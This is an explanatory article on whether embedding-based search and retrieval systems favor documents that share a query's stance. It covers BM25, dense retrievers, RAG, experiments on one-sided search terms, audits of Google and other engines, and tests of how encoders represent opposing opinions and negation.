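# Do Embedding-Based Search Systems Favor Documents That Agree With the Query?

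## How semantic search ranks documents, and what agreement bias would mean

Semantic search finds documents by their meaning. It converts the query and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Web search engines, recommendation services and AI chatbots use it, often together with older methods that match words. Developers usually judge such a system by whether it finds documents on the right subject. But many queries also express an opinion, and a system that ranks by closeness might favor documents that agree with it. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens.

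The tests depend on separating topic from stance, which is the side a text takes on a claim (for, against or neutral). "Nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad" have the same topic and opposite stances. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, sort documents by both. If someone asks for arguments that nuclear energy is good, an article praising reactors matches on topic and stance. An article attacking reactors is a hard negative, a document that looks relevant but is the wrong result. An article praising wind farms has a favorable stance but the wrong topic, and an article against wind farms matches on neither. The system should favor agreement here because the searcher asked for it. But someone who types "nuclear energy is good" to check whether the claim holds up needs both sides, and the system can't tell from the query which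 kind of searcher it is serving.

### Matching words

Before embeddings, search engines ranked documents by the words they shared with the query, and many still do. The standard formula is BM25, which researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It adds up a score for each query word t that occurs in a document d:

score(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives the word 45% of its full weight and ten occurrences give it 89%. The setting b controls how much the formula penalizes long documents.

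For the query "nuclear energy is good", the sentence "nuclear energy is bad" matches three of the four words that BM25 scores. The sentence "nuclear energy is good" scores slightly higher because it also matches "good", a common word with a low weight. An essay that argues for reactors without using the word "good" gets no higher score for agreeing with the query. BM25 does not represent opinion, but it can still favor one side if supporters and opponents of a claim use different vocabulary.

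### Matching vectors

Shared words are a poor guide to relevance when people describe the same thing differently. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of someone asking for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, when the passage with the answer calls Sauron a "villain". Embeddings can help a search system match the two. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text so that related texts get nearby vectors.

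A search system that ranks documents this way is a dense retriever. Karpukhin and colleagues built one for English Wikipedia, which they split into about 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and the team stored these vectors in an index before anyone asked a question. A second network turned each question into a vector of the same length, and the system returned the passages with the closest vectors. Engineers also call this design a bi-encoder or dual encoder, because it processes queries and documents separately.

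The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the document vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Karpukhin and colleagues used the dot product alone, which produces the same ranking when every vector has length 1. Opposite opinions need not have opposite vectors under this formula. The distance between the two nuclear sentences depends entirely on the model that produced their vectors.

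This retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 won on SQuAD, a dataset where people wrote each question while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Newer forms of word matching remain competitive. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets. The dense model NV-Embed-v2 came first on four of them but was slow, while SPLADE-v3, which learns a weight for each word from training data, scored nearly as well and ran much faster.

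### Reading the query and the document together

A dense retriever must compute each document's vector before it receives the query. Everything in a long article about reactors, including the side it takes and the points it concedes, has to fit into one list of numbers. In the Qwen3 embedding models (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*), that list has between 1,024 and 4,096 entries, depending on the model. *Autoregressive Ranking* (2026) proves that a dual encoder can rank the relevant documents correctly only if the number of entries grows linearly with the number of those documents.

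A cross-encoder avoids the problem by taking the query and document as one joined input (*PROD*, 2022), so the network can relate the words of one to the words of the other. Zhang and colleagues' version gives a language model the pair and an instruction, then computes the score by comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word. Such a model at least has a chance to detect that "bad" contradicts "good".

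Cross-encoders are slower because the network has to run again for every pair of query and document. *LaPraDoR* (2022) puts the speedup from searching a prepared index instead at ten times or more. Engineers therefore tend to let a fast retriever pick a set of candidates, perhaps a hundred, and then use a cross-encoder to rerank them. The reranker cannot recover a document that the retriever left out.

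### How training sets the distances

Nobody specifies by hand which texts should lie close together. Engineers train the encoder on pairs, each consisting of a query and a document that someone has labeled as relevant to it (the positive). Training pulls the query's vector toward the positive and pushes it away from other documents (the negatives). The usual objective is a loss function, a number that training tries to make small, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE. *Dialog Inpainting* (2022) gives a compact version for search, where s is cosine similarity and d⁺ is the positive:

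Loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d) / τ) ]

The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, so the fraction is the positive's share of the total. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the query. If the only negative is a recipe with a similarity of 0.2, the loss is about 0.000006, but if the negative has a similarity of 0.7, the loss is about 0.13. The model therefore learns most from hard negatives, which are nearly as similar to the query as the positive is. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and used the positives of the other questions as negatives. For each question, they also added one passage that BM25 had ranked highly although it lacked the answer. Zhang and colleagues also mine hard negatives,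 but they ignore any whose similarity exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1, because it may be an unlabeled relevant document.

The formula does not include stance. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible score tracks how much more likely a document is to be paired with this query than to be drawn at random. If people tend to pair an opinionated query with documents that agree with the query, the score partly measures agreement, but it need not if they pair by topic alone.

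### What reaches a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a language model answer from documents that a retriever has fetched. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it under that name. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

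where z runs over the K documents that the retriever ranks highest. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a document, and the second is the probability of the answer once the language model has that document as input. Lewis and colleagues trained with K set to 5 or 10, on an index of 21 million passages. Everything below the cutoff drops out of the sum. With K at 10, an article against nuclear energy in eleventh place contributes nothing, however good its arguments are.

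The language model can still use what it learned in its own training. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. But poor retrieval can also make a model's answers worse. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents. One was a short document constructed to repeat the name in a question without answering it, and the other contained the answer among unrelated sentences. The retrievers chose the document with the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. Language models that received the documents the retrievers favored did 34% worse than with no documents. Even when no opinion is involved, high similarity to a question does not reliably mean that a document helps to answer it.

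### Three preferences that look alike

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek out, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favor what they already believe. A person who is sure that nuclear energy is dangerous may look up accidents, doubt the safety statistics and later recall only the accidents. A retriever has no beliefs, but its results can be as one-sided as that person's reading. This can happen in several ways, with different causes and remedies.

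A search system has an own-stance preference if it tends to rank documents higher when they share the query's stance, so the side it favors changes when the query's stance is reversed. Chen and Choi (2024) call this retriever sycophancy in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*. A system has an affirmation preference if it tends to answer a neutral yes-or-no question with documents that say yes. Chen and Choi observed this too, finding that when the top five results covered only one side of a question, it was more often the supporting side. A system has a fixed preference if it favors the same side whichever stance the query takes.

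The table shows which preference would lift each document, assuming that the fixed preference is in favor of nuclear energy.

| Query | Document: "nuclear energy is good" | Document: "nuclear energy is bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Nuclear energy is good" (or "Is nuclear energy good?") | Own-stance (for the statement), affirmation (for the question), fixed | None |
| "Nuclear energy is bad" (or "Is nuclear energy bad?") | Fixed | Own-stance (for the statement), affirmation (for the question) |

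An experiment that uses only the top row cannot distinguish the explanations. If the system has a fixed preference, the same document will rank first even when the query is reversed. Comparing statements with questions helps distinguish own-stance from affirmation, but only partly, because a question like "Is nuclear energy bad?" already implies some concern.

A retriever can have more than one preference at a time. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, offer a way to separate them, which they apply to left-leaning and right-leaning news. They subtract the number of results on one side from the number on the other and divide by the length of the list. In the nuclear example, seven results for and three against give a lean of +0.4. Suppose "nuclear energy is good" returns this list, and "nuclear energy is bad" returns five results on each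 side, a lean of 0. The gap of 0.4 between the two leans reflects an own-stance preference, and their average of +0.2 reflects a fixed preference for pro-nuclear documents. The second list looks balanced only because the two preferences cancel out. Tang and colleagues found such a gap in BM25 and in all five dense retrievers they tested, so embeddings cannot be the only cause.

Fixed preferences can come from the collection, if most of its documents take one side, or from the model. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, trained a simple classifier on document vectors alone, with no query. On many datasets, it could distinguish documents that annotators had labeled relevant from documents that nobody had judged. Dense retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents that the classifier scored low, and the effect was weaker and less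 consistent in BM25. The favored documents tended to be self-contained overviews of mainstream topics, while the disfavored ones tended to be niche, fragmentary or highly technical. The study did not examine opinions, but if supporters of nuclear energy mostly published overviews and opponents mostly published engineering reports, a retriever with this preference would also favor the supporters' side.

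### Where a preference can enter

The collection of documents and the training of the models are settled before anyone searches, and both can tilt every later step. The search itself then runs in this order:

1. The searcher chooses the words, and people often put what they already believe into them.
2. The system may rewrite the query. Among the methods that Velev and Spitz tested, some have a language model write a passage that would answer the question and then search with that passage. If the passage takes a side, so does the search.
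3. The encoder turns the query into a vector, which may preserve much or little of the opinion in it, depending on the training data.
4. The retriever compares this vector with the stored ones and cuts off the list. The balance of the collection has its effect here, as does any learned preference for certain documents.
5. A reranker may reorder what is left, and its own training can add a preference.
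6. A person or a language model reads the results and may give more weight to those that agree with the query. In the case of a search agent, a language model that writes its own queries and decides when to stop, the reading also shapes the next query, so a slant from one round can carry over into the next.

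## What people type and what search engines return

A search can favor one side before any ranking takes place, because the searcher chooses the words. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) used 21 studies with 9,906 participants to examine how much people's beliefs affect those words and whether the results then keep those beliefs in place. Scientific American reports that when participants looked up the health effects of caffeine, one typed "caffeine negative effects" and others typed "benefits of caffeine".

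### How beliefs affect search terms

In one of these studies, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned. Most terms were neutral, but on every topic people's terms tended to lean toward what they already believed, with weak correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, but beliefs still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how those terms leaned.

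Few people seem to do this on purpose. In the food and drink study, 8% of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. In the other studies that included this question, the share was between 5% and 11%. People may not know or admit their motives, but these answers suggest that many one-sided searches come from people who want the truth.

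People also type one-sided searches outside the laboratory. Raters judged 26% of 73 common Google searches about caffeine to be one-sided. Leung and Urminsky also looked at Google searches between the US presidential election of November 2020 and the inauguration. Residents of states with a larger Republican vote tended to search more for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases with Biden's name. The correlation was 0.53, but it compares whole states, and averages over many people usually correlate more strongly than individual answers do. It therefore does not show that individuals' beliefs have a larger effect than the experiments found.

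### What happens when the words are reversed

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned each of 1,658 people one of two opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", instead of letting them choose their own words. Participants typed the term into Google, uploaded a screenshot of the results and rated their own opinion. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar beliefs beforehand, so a difference afterward should come from the search.

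| Topic | Self-chosen terms that leaned one way | Correlation of belief and term | Gap in belief after opposite searches (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Bitcoin's effect on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

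The last column shows Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average beliefs divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a d of 1.39 means the average person who searched for "Nuclear energy is good" ended up more favorable toward nuclear energy than about 92% of those who searched for the opposite. For crime rates, the figure is about 61%.

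The search terms might have influenced people's beliefs regardless of the results Google returned. To check this, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same page of caffeine results but told one group that it came from a search for benefits, another that it came from a search for risks, and a third that it came from a search for both. The three groups' beliefs did not differ detectably. A sample of this size would have easily revealed a gap as large as the one in the main caffeine study, so that gap must have come mostly from the results.

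Google therefore responds to the direction of a query strongly enough to change what people think. A fixed preference alone cannot explain the gap between the two groups. But queries that state an opinion, such as "nuclear energy is good", test agreement better than queries that name a subtopic, such as "caffeine health benefits", where an article about benefits is what the searcher asked for. The nuclear energy pair produced the largest gap.

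Two of the effect sizes in the paper look like misprints. In one study, participants named a food and typed their own query, but the researchers secretly showed them Google's results for that food's "health benefits" or "health risks". Average beliefs were 4.30 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The paper gives d as 1.97, but the test statistic, t(672) = 4.51, implies about 0.35. These figures imply a standard deviation close to 1.97, which may have been printed as d by mistake. In another study, 774 people, split across four topics, read ChatGPT's answers to one of two opposite queries. The paper reports d as 0.1 for caffeine and 0.50 to 0.53 for the other topics, all with p below 0.001. Only about 190 people would have read the caffeine answers, and with a sample that small, d would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach that level of significance.

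A one-sided search can affect behavior too. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

These experiments gave everyone a one-sided query, whereas most people write neutral ones. To estimate the effect on ordinary searches, Leung and Urminsky had 751 people rate their beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Some chose their own search terms, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterward among people who chose their own terms, and 0.55 points among those who used the broad query. The direction of people's own search terms accounted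 for only about 0.045 of the 0.64 points, so they mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

Other experiments have found that search results affect beliefs less, or not at all. Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, asked 255 people to imagine preparing for a debate on whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten results. In the slanted versions, the top six took one side and two near the bottom took the other. The slant affected how people used the page, but it did not directly affect how much their attitudes changed. Attitude change depended instead on how strong people's attitudes had been and how much they favored agreeable results. Every page gave access to both sides, and many people have firm views on abortion, which may explain the contrast with the caffeine findings. Leung and Urminsky expect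 smaller effects where people resist changing their minds.

Searching can also correct a belief. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports that, in an experiment on misinformation about South Korea and ethnic Koreans in Japan, searching reduced false beliefs on average. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support. But *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that when people searched online to check news articles, they became 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true and 7.2 points more likely to believe true ones. The effect of a search evidently depends on both what is available to find and what the searcher hopes to find.

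### Prompting users and broadening results

If wording is part of the problem, a second search might help. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 130 participants and found no evidence that searching again weakened the correlation between earlier and later beliefs, which was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one. That difference could be due to chance, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

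Prompting people to consider the opposite search term worked better. In a study of 431 people, each searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Half first had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. The gap between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points with this prompt and 1.67 points without it. Leung and Urminsky say such prompts have limited efficacy because a gap remained, but the prompt cut the gap by almost half. People may not stop to consider such a question in everyday use.

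The alternative is to change the results. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that looked ordinary but could replace a user's query with a broader one or mix the results of the two queries. In one test, 193 people researched caffeine. Some saw Google's top ten results for their own query, while others saw those results alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The second group's beliefs about caffeine were half a point more positive on average. In another test, 770 people looked up how age affects thinking. Those who saw results from both sides rated the effect of age 0.6 points more positively than those who saw results for their own query. A chatbot that gave balanced answers produced a similar difference in a test with 793 people. Participants did not rate the broader material as less useful or relevant.

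These tests show that broader results change beliefs, but not that people who disagreed moved closer together. The averages rose partly because people's own searches had turned up negative material. In an earlier version of the caffeine test, results for participants' own search terms left them about as negative as results for health risks did. The 751-person study provides better evidence on disagreement, because in it the broad query slightly weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs (p = 0.029). None of this shows that beliefs became more accurate, and the researchers warn that broader results can also expose people to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen.

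### How a search audit works

An audit examines a search engine's results directly instead of inferring them from people's beliefs. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (Perreault, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as a set of inputs and the corresponding outputs. Its inputs were 161 queries about the 2022 US midterm elections, sent to Google from 786 locations, and its outputs were 3.45 million pages of results. Auditors then label each result, for example by its stance or its publisher's politics, and compare the labels across queries, users, places or search engines.

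In *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) searched Google and Bing news for 57 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should Abortion Be Legal?", from ProCon.org, a website about public controversies. They sent each question to both search engines at nearly the same time, using private browsing so that past activity would not affect the results. Three paid workers read each of the top ten articles and labeled it as pro, against, neutral or not relevant. Two workers gave an article the same label only about half the time.

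The team then calculated several measures of bias. The simplest is the measure of lean that Tang and colleagues used for news, applied to "pro" and "against" articles. Another gives more weight to results near the top, where people are more likely to look:

bias = Σᵢ (proᵢ − againstᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here i is an article's position on the page. The term proᵢ is 1 if the article supports the claim and 0 otherwise, and againstᵢ works the same way for opposing articles. Suppose a search for "Is nuclear energy good?" returns this page:

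| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Pro | Pro | Neutral | Pro | Neutral | Neutral | Against | Neutral | Against | Against |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Each side has three articles, so the simple measure is zero. The weighted measure is 2.06 − 0.92 = 1.14 in favor of nuclear energy, because all the supporting articles rank above the opposing ones.

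Averaged over all 57 questions, the weighted bias was 0.11 for both search engines, which was not statistically different from zero. Every query was a neutral yes-or-no question, so this is a direct test for an affirmation preference, and Gezici and colleagues found no clear sign of one. Individual result pages often leaned one way, however. When the team averaged the size of the bias regardless of direction, the weighted scores were 1.34 and 1.08, about as lopsided as the nuclear example. The "pro" and "against" leans largely canceled out across topics, and some lopsidedness is inevitable with only ten results.

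A different pattern appeared when the team labeled stances as liberal or conservative. Supporting legal abortion counts as liberal, for example, while supporting the US embargo against Cuba counts as conservative. By the simple measure, the average page had 1.3 or 1.4 more liberal articles than conservative ones, depending on the search engine. Whether this apparent fixed preference counts as bias depends on the baseline. Gezici and colleagues treated an even split as ideal. If most news articles on a question take one side, a search engine that returned articles in the same proportion would be scored as biased.

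The team never reversed a question, so their audit could not detect a preference for results that share the query's stance. The audit is also dated, because they submitted the paper in February 2020, well before search engines began putting AI-generated summaries above their results.

### The filter bubble dispute

Most audits of political searches grew out of a worry about filter bubbles, a term Eli Pariser popularized in a 2011 book. Algorithms might learn each person's preferences and then mostly show them agreeable content, so that people with different politics would see different results even if they typed the same words. Perreault and colleagues note in their review that audits over the following decade found little evidence of this on Google.

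Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, asked 1,045 liberals and conservatives in California, Ohio and Texas what they would type to learn about a Senate candidate. They ran 1,878 different queries through a browser with no search history. This ruled out most personalization, so the two groups' searches differed mainly in wording.

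Trielli and Diakopoulos measured the overlap between the groups by dividing the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 different queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common, so the overlap was 29/170, or 0.17. Across candidates, the overlap averaged 0.17 for queries but 0.45 for the web pages that Google returned. When they removed the shared queries, the overlap in results fell by only 16%. The groups also saw nearly the same mix of websites, with an average correlation of 0.985 between how often each site appeared for one group and for the other. They call this a mainstreaming effect.

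This result is limited evidence that wording hardly matters, because few of the queries expressed an opinion. About 54% consisted only of a candidate's name or a description of the race, according to the paper's categories. Only 1% asked whether a candidate was good or bad. The comparison of websites also misses differences within a site, because a newspaper can publish articles for and against the same candidate.

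Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, studied real searches by volunteers who installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The team also recorded which sites the volunteers visited. It obtained usable search results from 276 volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared its articles on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

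The table shows how far apart strong Republicans and strong Democrats were on this scale.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from search results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Partisans saw slightly different search results, and differences in age, other demographic traits and query wording largely explained the gap. They differed more in what they clicked on, and most in the news they visited overall. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices matter more than Google's algorithm.

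The wording of people's queries was associated with the politics of the news they saw. The researchers adjusted for wording to test whether Google treated Democrats and Republicans differently. But if Google gives partisan results to partisan queries, this adjustment removes that effect from the comparison. The study is therefore good evidence against a large filter bubble but weak evidence against a preference for documents that agree with the query.

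Two people can also receive the same links with slanted text beneath them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, looked at snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each link. They gave words and phrases a score based on how often politicians of each party used them:

score = (R − D) / (R + D)

R and D are the phrase's frequencies in Republican and Democratic texts. "Death tax" scored 0.98 and "climate crisis" scored −0.91. In October 2018 the team searched for politicians' names and partisan phrases, some of which expressed a clear opinion, such as "obamacare disaster", and collected 88,745 pages of results. Between 54% and 58% of the snippets were more partisan than the web page they came from, and 19% to 24% leaned the opposite way.

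The amplification appeared for both left-leaning and right-leaning queries. Hu and colleagues doubt that Google intended it. Google's system tended to take text from near the top of a page, where journalists often put partisan terms and quotations from politicians. The study compared each snippet with its page, so it does not show whether Google ranked pages higher when they agreed with the query.

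### Audits of the 2024 elections

More recent audits cover search engines closer to the current ones, but they measure different things. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) searched for each of the same 57 ProCon.org questions alone, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. They ran the searches on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News in fall 2024 and rated the political leaning of the sources in the top 20 results.

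The "Trump" queries returned more left-leaning outlets on all three search engines, the opposite of what we would expect if the engines matched the politics of a query to the politics of a source. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be deliberately balancing the query, or that news outlets write more about politicians they oppose. The second explanation requires no deliberate balancing, because including Trump's name in a query doesn't indicate a view of him, and a critical article matches the query as well as an admiring one.

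Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, audited the main Google and Bing searches before the same election. They used automated browsers in different places to search for Democratic candidates, Republican candidates and neutral terms. Both search engines tended to favor left-leaning media, though how much depended on which party the query was about. The ordinary results varied little with the place and time of the search, while the news boxes and other added elements varied more.

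Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) reached what may seem like the opposite conclusion in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they sent neutral queries such as "European elections 2024" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo and collected about 4,360 pages of results. They counted which politicians, parties and issues appeared in headlines and web addresses, rather than rating sources. In Europe, results from all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, and more than polls, past elections or media coverage would predict. For queries about important issues in the US election, 83% of Google's results covered topics that mattered more to Republican voters. The share was still 62% after the team left out the economy, which matters to voters of both parties.

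These findings can all be true at once. A left-leaning newspaper's article about Trump's immigration policy counts as left-leaning if auditors rate the source and as Republican if they rate the topic. Neither label indicates whether the article supports the policy. Damião and colleagues found a fixed preference in what the search engines emphasized, but their queries took no side, so they could not test whether the engines favor results that agree with a slanted query.

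### Why the audits seem to disagree

Much of the dispute comes from treating separate effects as one. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both search for their senator's name. If they get different results, the search engine is personalizing by user, which the audits found little of. If they get the same results but open different links, the difference comes from their own choices, which Robertson and colleagues found more of. But if one searches for the senator's achievements and the other for the senator's scandals, they can get very different results without any personalization.

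Leung and Urminsky found this last effect. It is compatible with the mainstreaming that Trielli and Diakopoulos observed, because a query like "Nuclear energy is bad" contains an opinion for the search engine to match, while a name does not. Similarly, Makhortykh and colleagues cite earlier work in which right-leaning queries about migration returned more anti-migration opinions.

There is still little evidence on opinionated queries. None of the audits above ran the obvious test, which is to send search engines pairs of opposite statements on many topics and label the stance of every result. Leung and Urminsky did use opposite statements, but for most topics they measured people's beliefs after the search rather than the stance of the results. Their experiments are strong evidence that opposite wordings bring up different material, but they do not show how many results on each page agreed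 with the query.

### Why audits cannot isolate embeddings

Even that audit would not show which part of a search engine was responsible. Google lists relevance, quality, usability and context as its ranking criteria. According to Makhortykh and colleagues, search rankings also depend on how recent a page is, how well it works on a phone and which other sites link to it. The companies do not publish how they combine these signals, and an embedding could be at most one of the signals.

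A preference for agreement could come from plain word matching, since Tang and colleagues also found one in BM25, which doesn't use embeddings. Gezici and colleagues point out that a page of results may also be skewed because the collection is, and that labeling enough documents to tell whether the collection or the ranking is responsible would be too expensive. A search engine may even change the query before it searches. When Leung and Urminsky gave "nuclear energy is good" to the AI-assisted version of Bing, it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons", though it did not broaden every query this way.

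A search engine can return balanced results even if its embedding favors agreement, because another signal may hide the effect. Trielli and Diakopoulos could not tell whether Google's common results came from a deliberate policy, strict quality standards or a shortage of websites about each candidate. Outsiders can change the query, location and time of a search, but they cannot rerun it without the embedding. Isolating the embedding's effect requires a collection of documents with known stances and a retriever that researchers can replace while keeping everything else the same.

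## Where opposing opinions lie in embedding space

Encoders usually place two statements that disagree close together, sometimes closer than two statements that express the same opinion in different words. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) give the example of someone who wrote "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". The encoder sentence-T5-XL gave this statement a cosine similarity of 0.87 with a version that reversed the opinion in similar wording, and 0.82 with a version that expressed the same opinion in different words.

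The team used a language model to rewrite each of 875 real statements in two ways, one that kept the opinion and one that changed it. The test is deliberately hard, because the rewrite that changed the opinion is always closer to the original in wording. Sentence-T5-XL placed the rewrite that kept the opinion closer to the original in 48% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three other widely used encoders did so in 27%, 8% and 6%. The same encoders did better on unaltered statements from online deliberation platforms, where participants write opinions and rate each other's. They placed the statement that a participant preferred closer to the participant's own in 58% to 65% of comparisons.

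### Arguments for and against a claim

Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, tested arguments from longer-running debates on Kialo, a website where people post points for and against a claim and then argue over those points. For example, in response to the claim that Ukraine should surrender to save lives, one user argued that saving lives matters more than politics, and another argued that surrender would lead to more deaths in the long term.

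*NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization* (Ghafouri, 2024) compares the cosine similarities of agreeing and disagreeing pairs of arguments, computed with all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular small encoder. The two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. Their KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.004. NV-Embed-v1, a much larger encoder, also failed to separate them. A pair's similarity therefore gave almost no clue as to whether the two arguments agreed, though this does not mean that every opposing pair had nearly identical vectors. Sparacino and colleagues found a related weakness in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, where removing the words that expressed a stance barely changed the similarity.

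Ghafouri and colleagues then trained the small encoder to separate the sides, using about 970,000 pairs of arguments and 300,000 triplets. Each triplet contained a claim, an argument for it (pro) and an argument against it (con). The loss for a triplet was

Loss = max(D(claim, pro) − D(claim, con) + m, 0)

where D is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the opposing argument is farther from the claim than the supporting one by at least m. For pairs, a similar loss pulled agreeing arguments together and pushed opposing ones apart.

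This training raised the KL divergence on unseen debates from 0.004 to 0.44, even though the team adjusted only about 2% as many parameters as the encoder contains. The encoder's scores matched human ratings of sentence similarity almost as well as before, with the correlation falling from 0.83 to 0.80. Adjusting all the parameters raised the divergence further, to 0.71, but lowered the correlation to 0.63. An encoder can therefore learn to separate opinions, but separating them too strongly makes it worse at judging other kinds of similarity.

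The team also used both encoders to search 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress. It kept every tweet whose similarity to the query exceeded a cutoff and counted how many came from each party.

| Query | Original encoder | Stance-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "Abortion is healthcare" | 98 Democratic, 31 Republican | 43 Democratic, 4 Republican |
| "Abortion is murder" | 46 Democratic, 95 Republican | 3 Democratic, 12 Republican |

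The share of tweets from the party that matched the query rose from 76% to 91% for the first query and from 67% to 80% for the second. The trained encoder returned far fewer tweets, only 15 for "Abortion is murder", which makes the improvement less certain.

The original encoder's results are more surprising, because it could barely distinguish agreement from disagreement on Kialo. By the measure of lean that Tang and colleagues used for news, its results lean toward Democrats by 0.52 for one query and toward Republicans by 0.35 for the other, a gap of 0.87. Some of the gap must come from the slogans, since each party has its own vocabulary for abortion. An author's party is also only a rough guide to the view expressed in a tweet. The encoder made obvious mistakes too. Four of the five closest tweets that Ghafouri lists for "Abortion is healthcare" came from Republicans who were denying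 it.

### Texts that differ by a negation

Negation offers a simpler test, because a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a text and leave nearly everything else unchanged. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of documents that differ mainly by a negation. In one pair, both documents describe how steel replaced nickel in coins, but one makes an exception for the United States and Canada. For each document, paid workers wrote a query that the other could not answer. The queries for the coin pair were about which countries replaced nickel and which did not. The workers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the documents, so matching words offers almost no help in telling them apart.

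A search system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking would succeed 25% of the time (½ × ½). Three people each tried ten pairs and got them all right, while no dense retriever scored above 12%.

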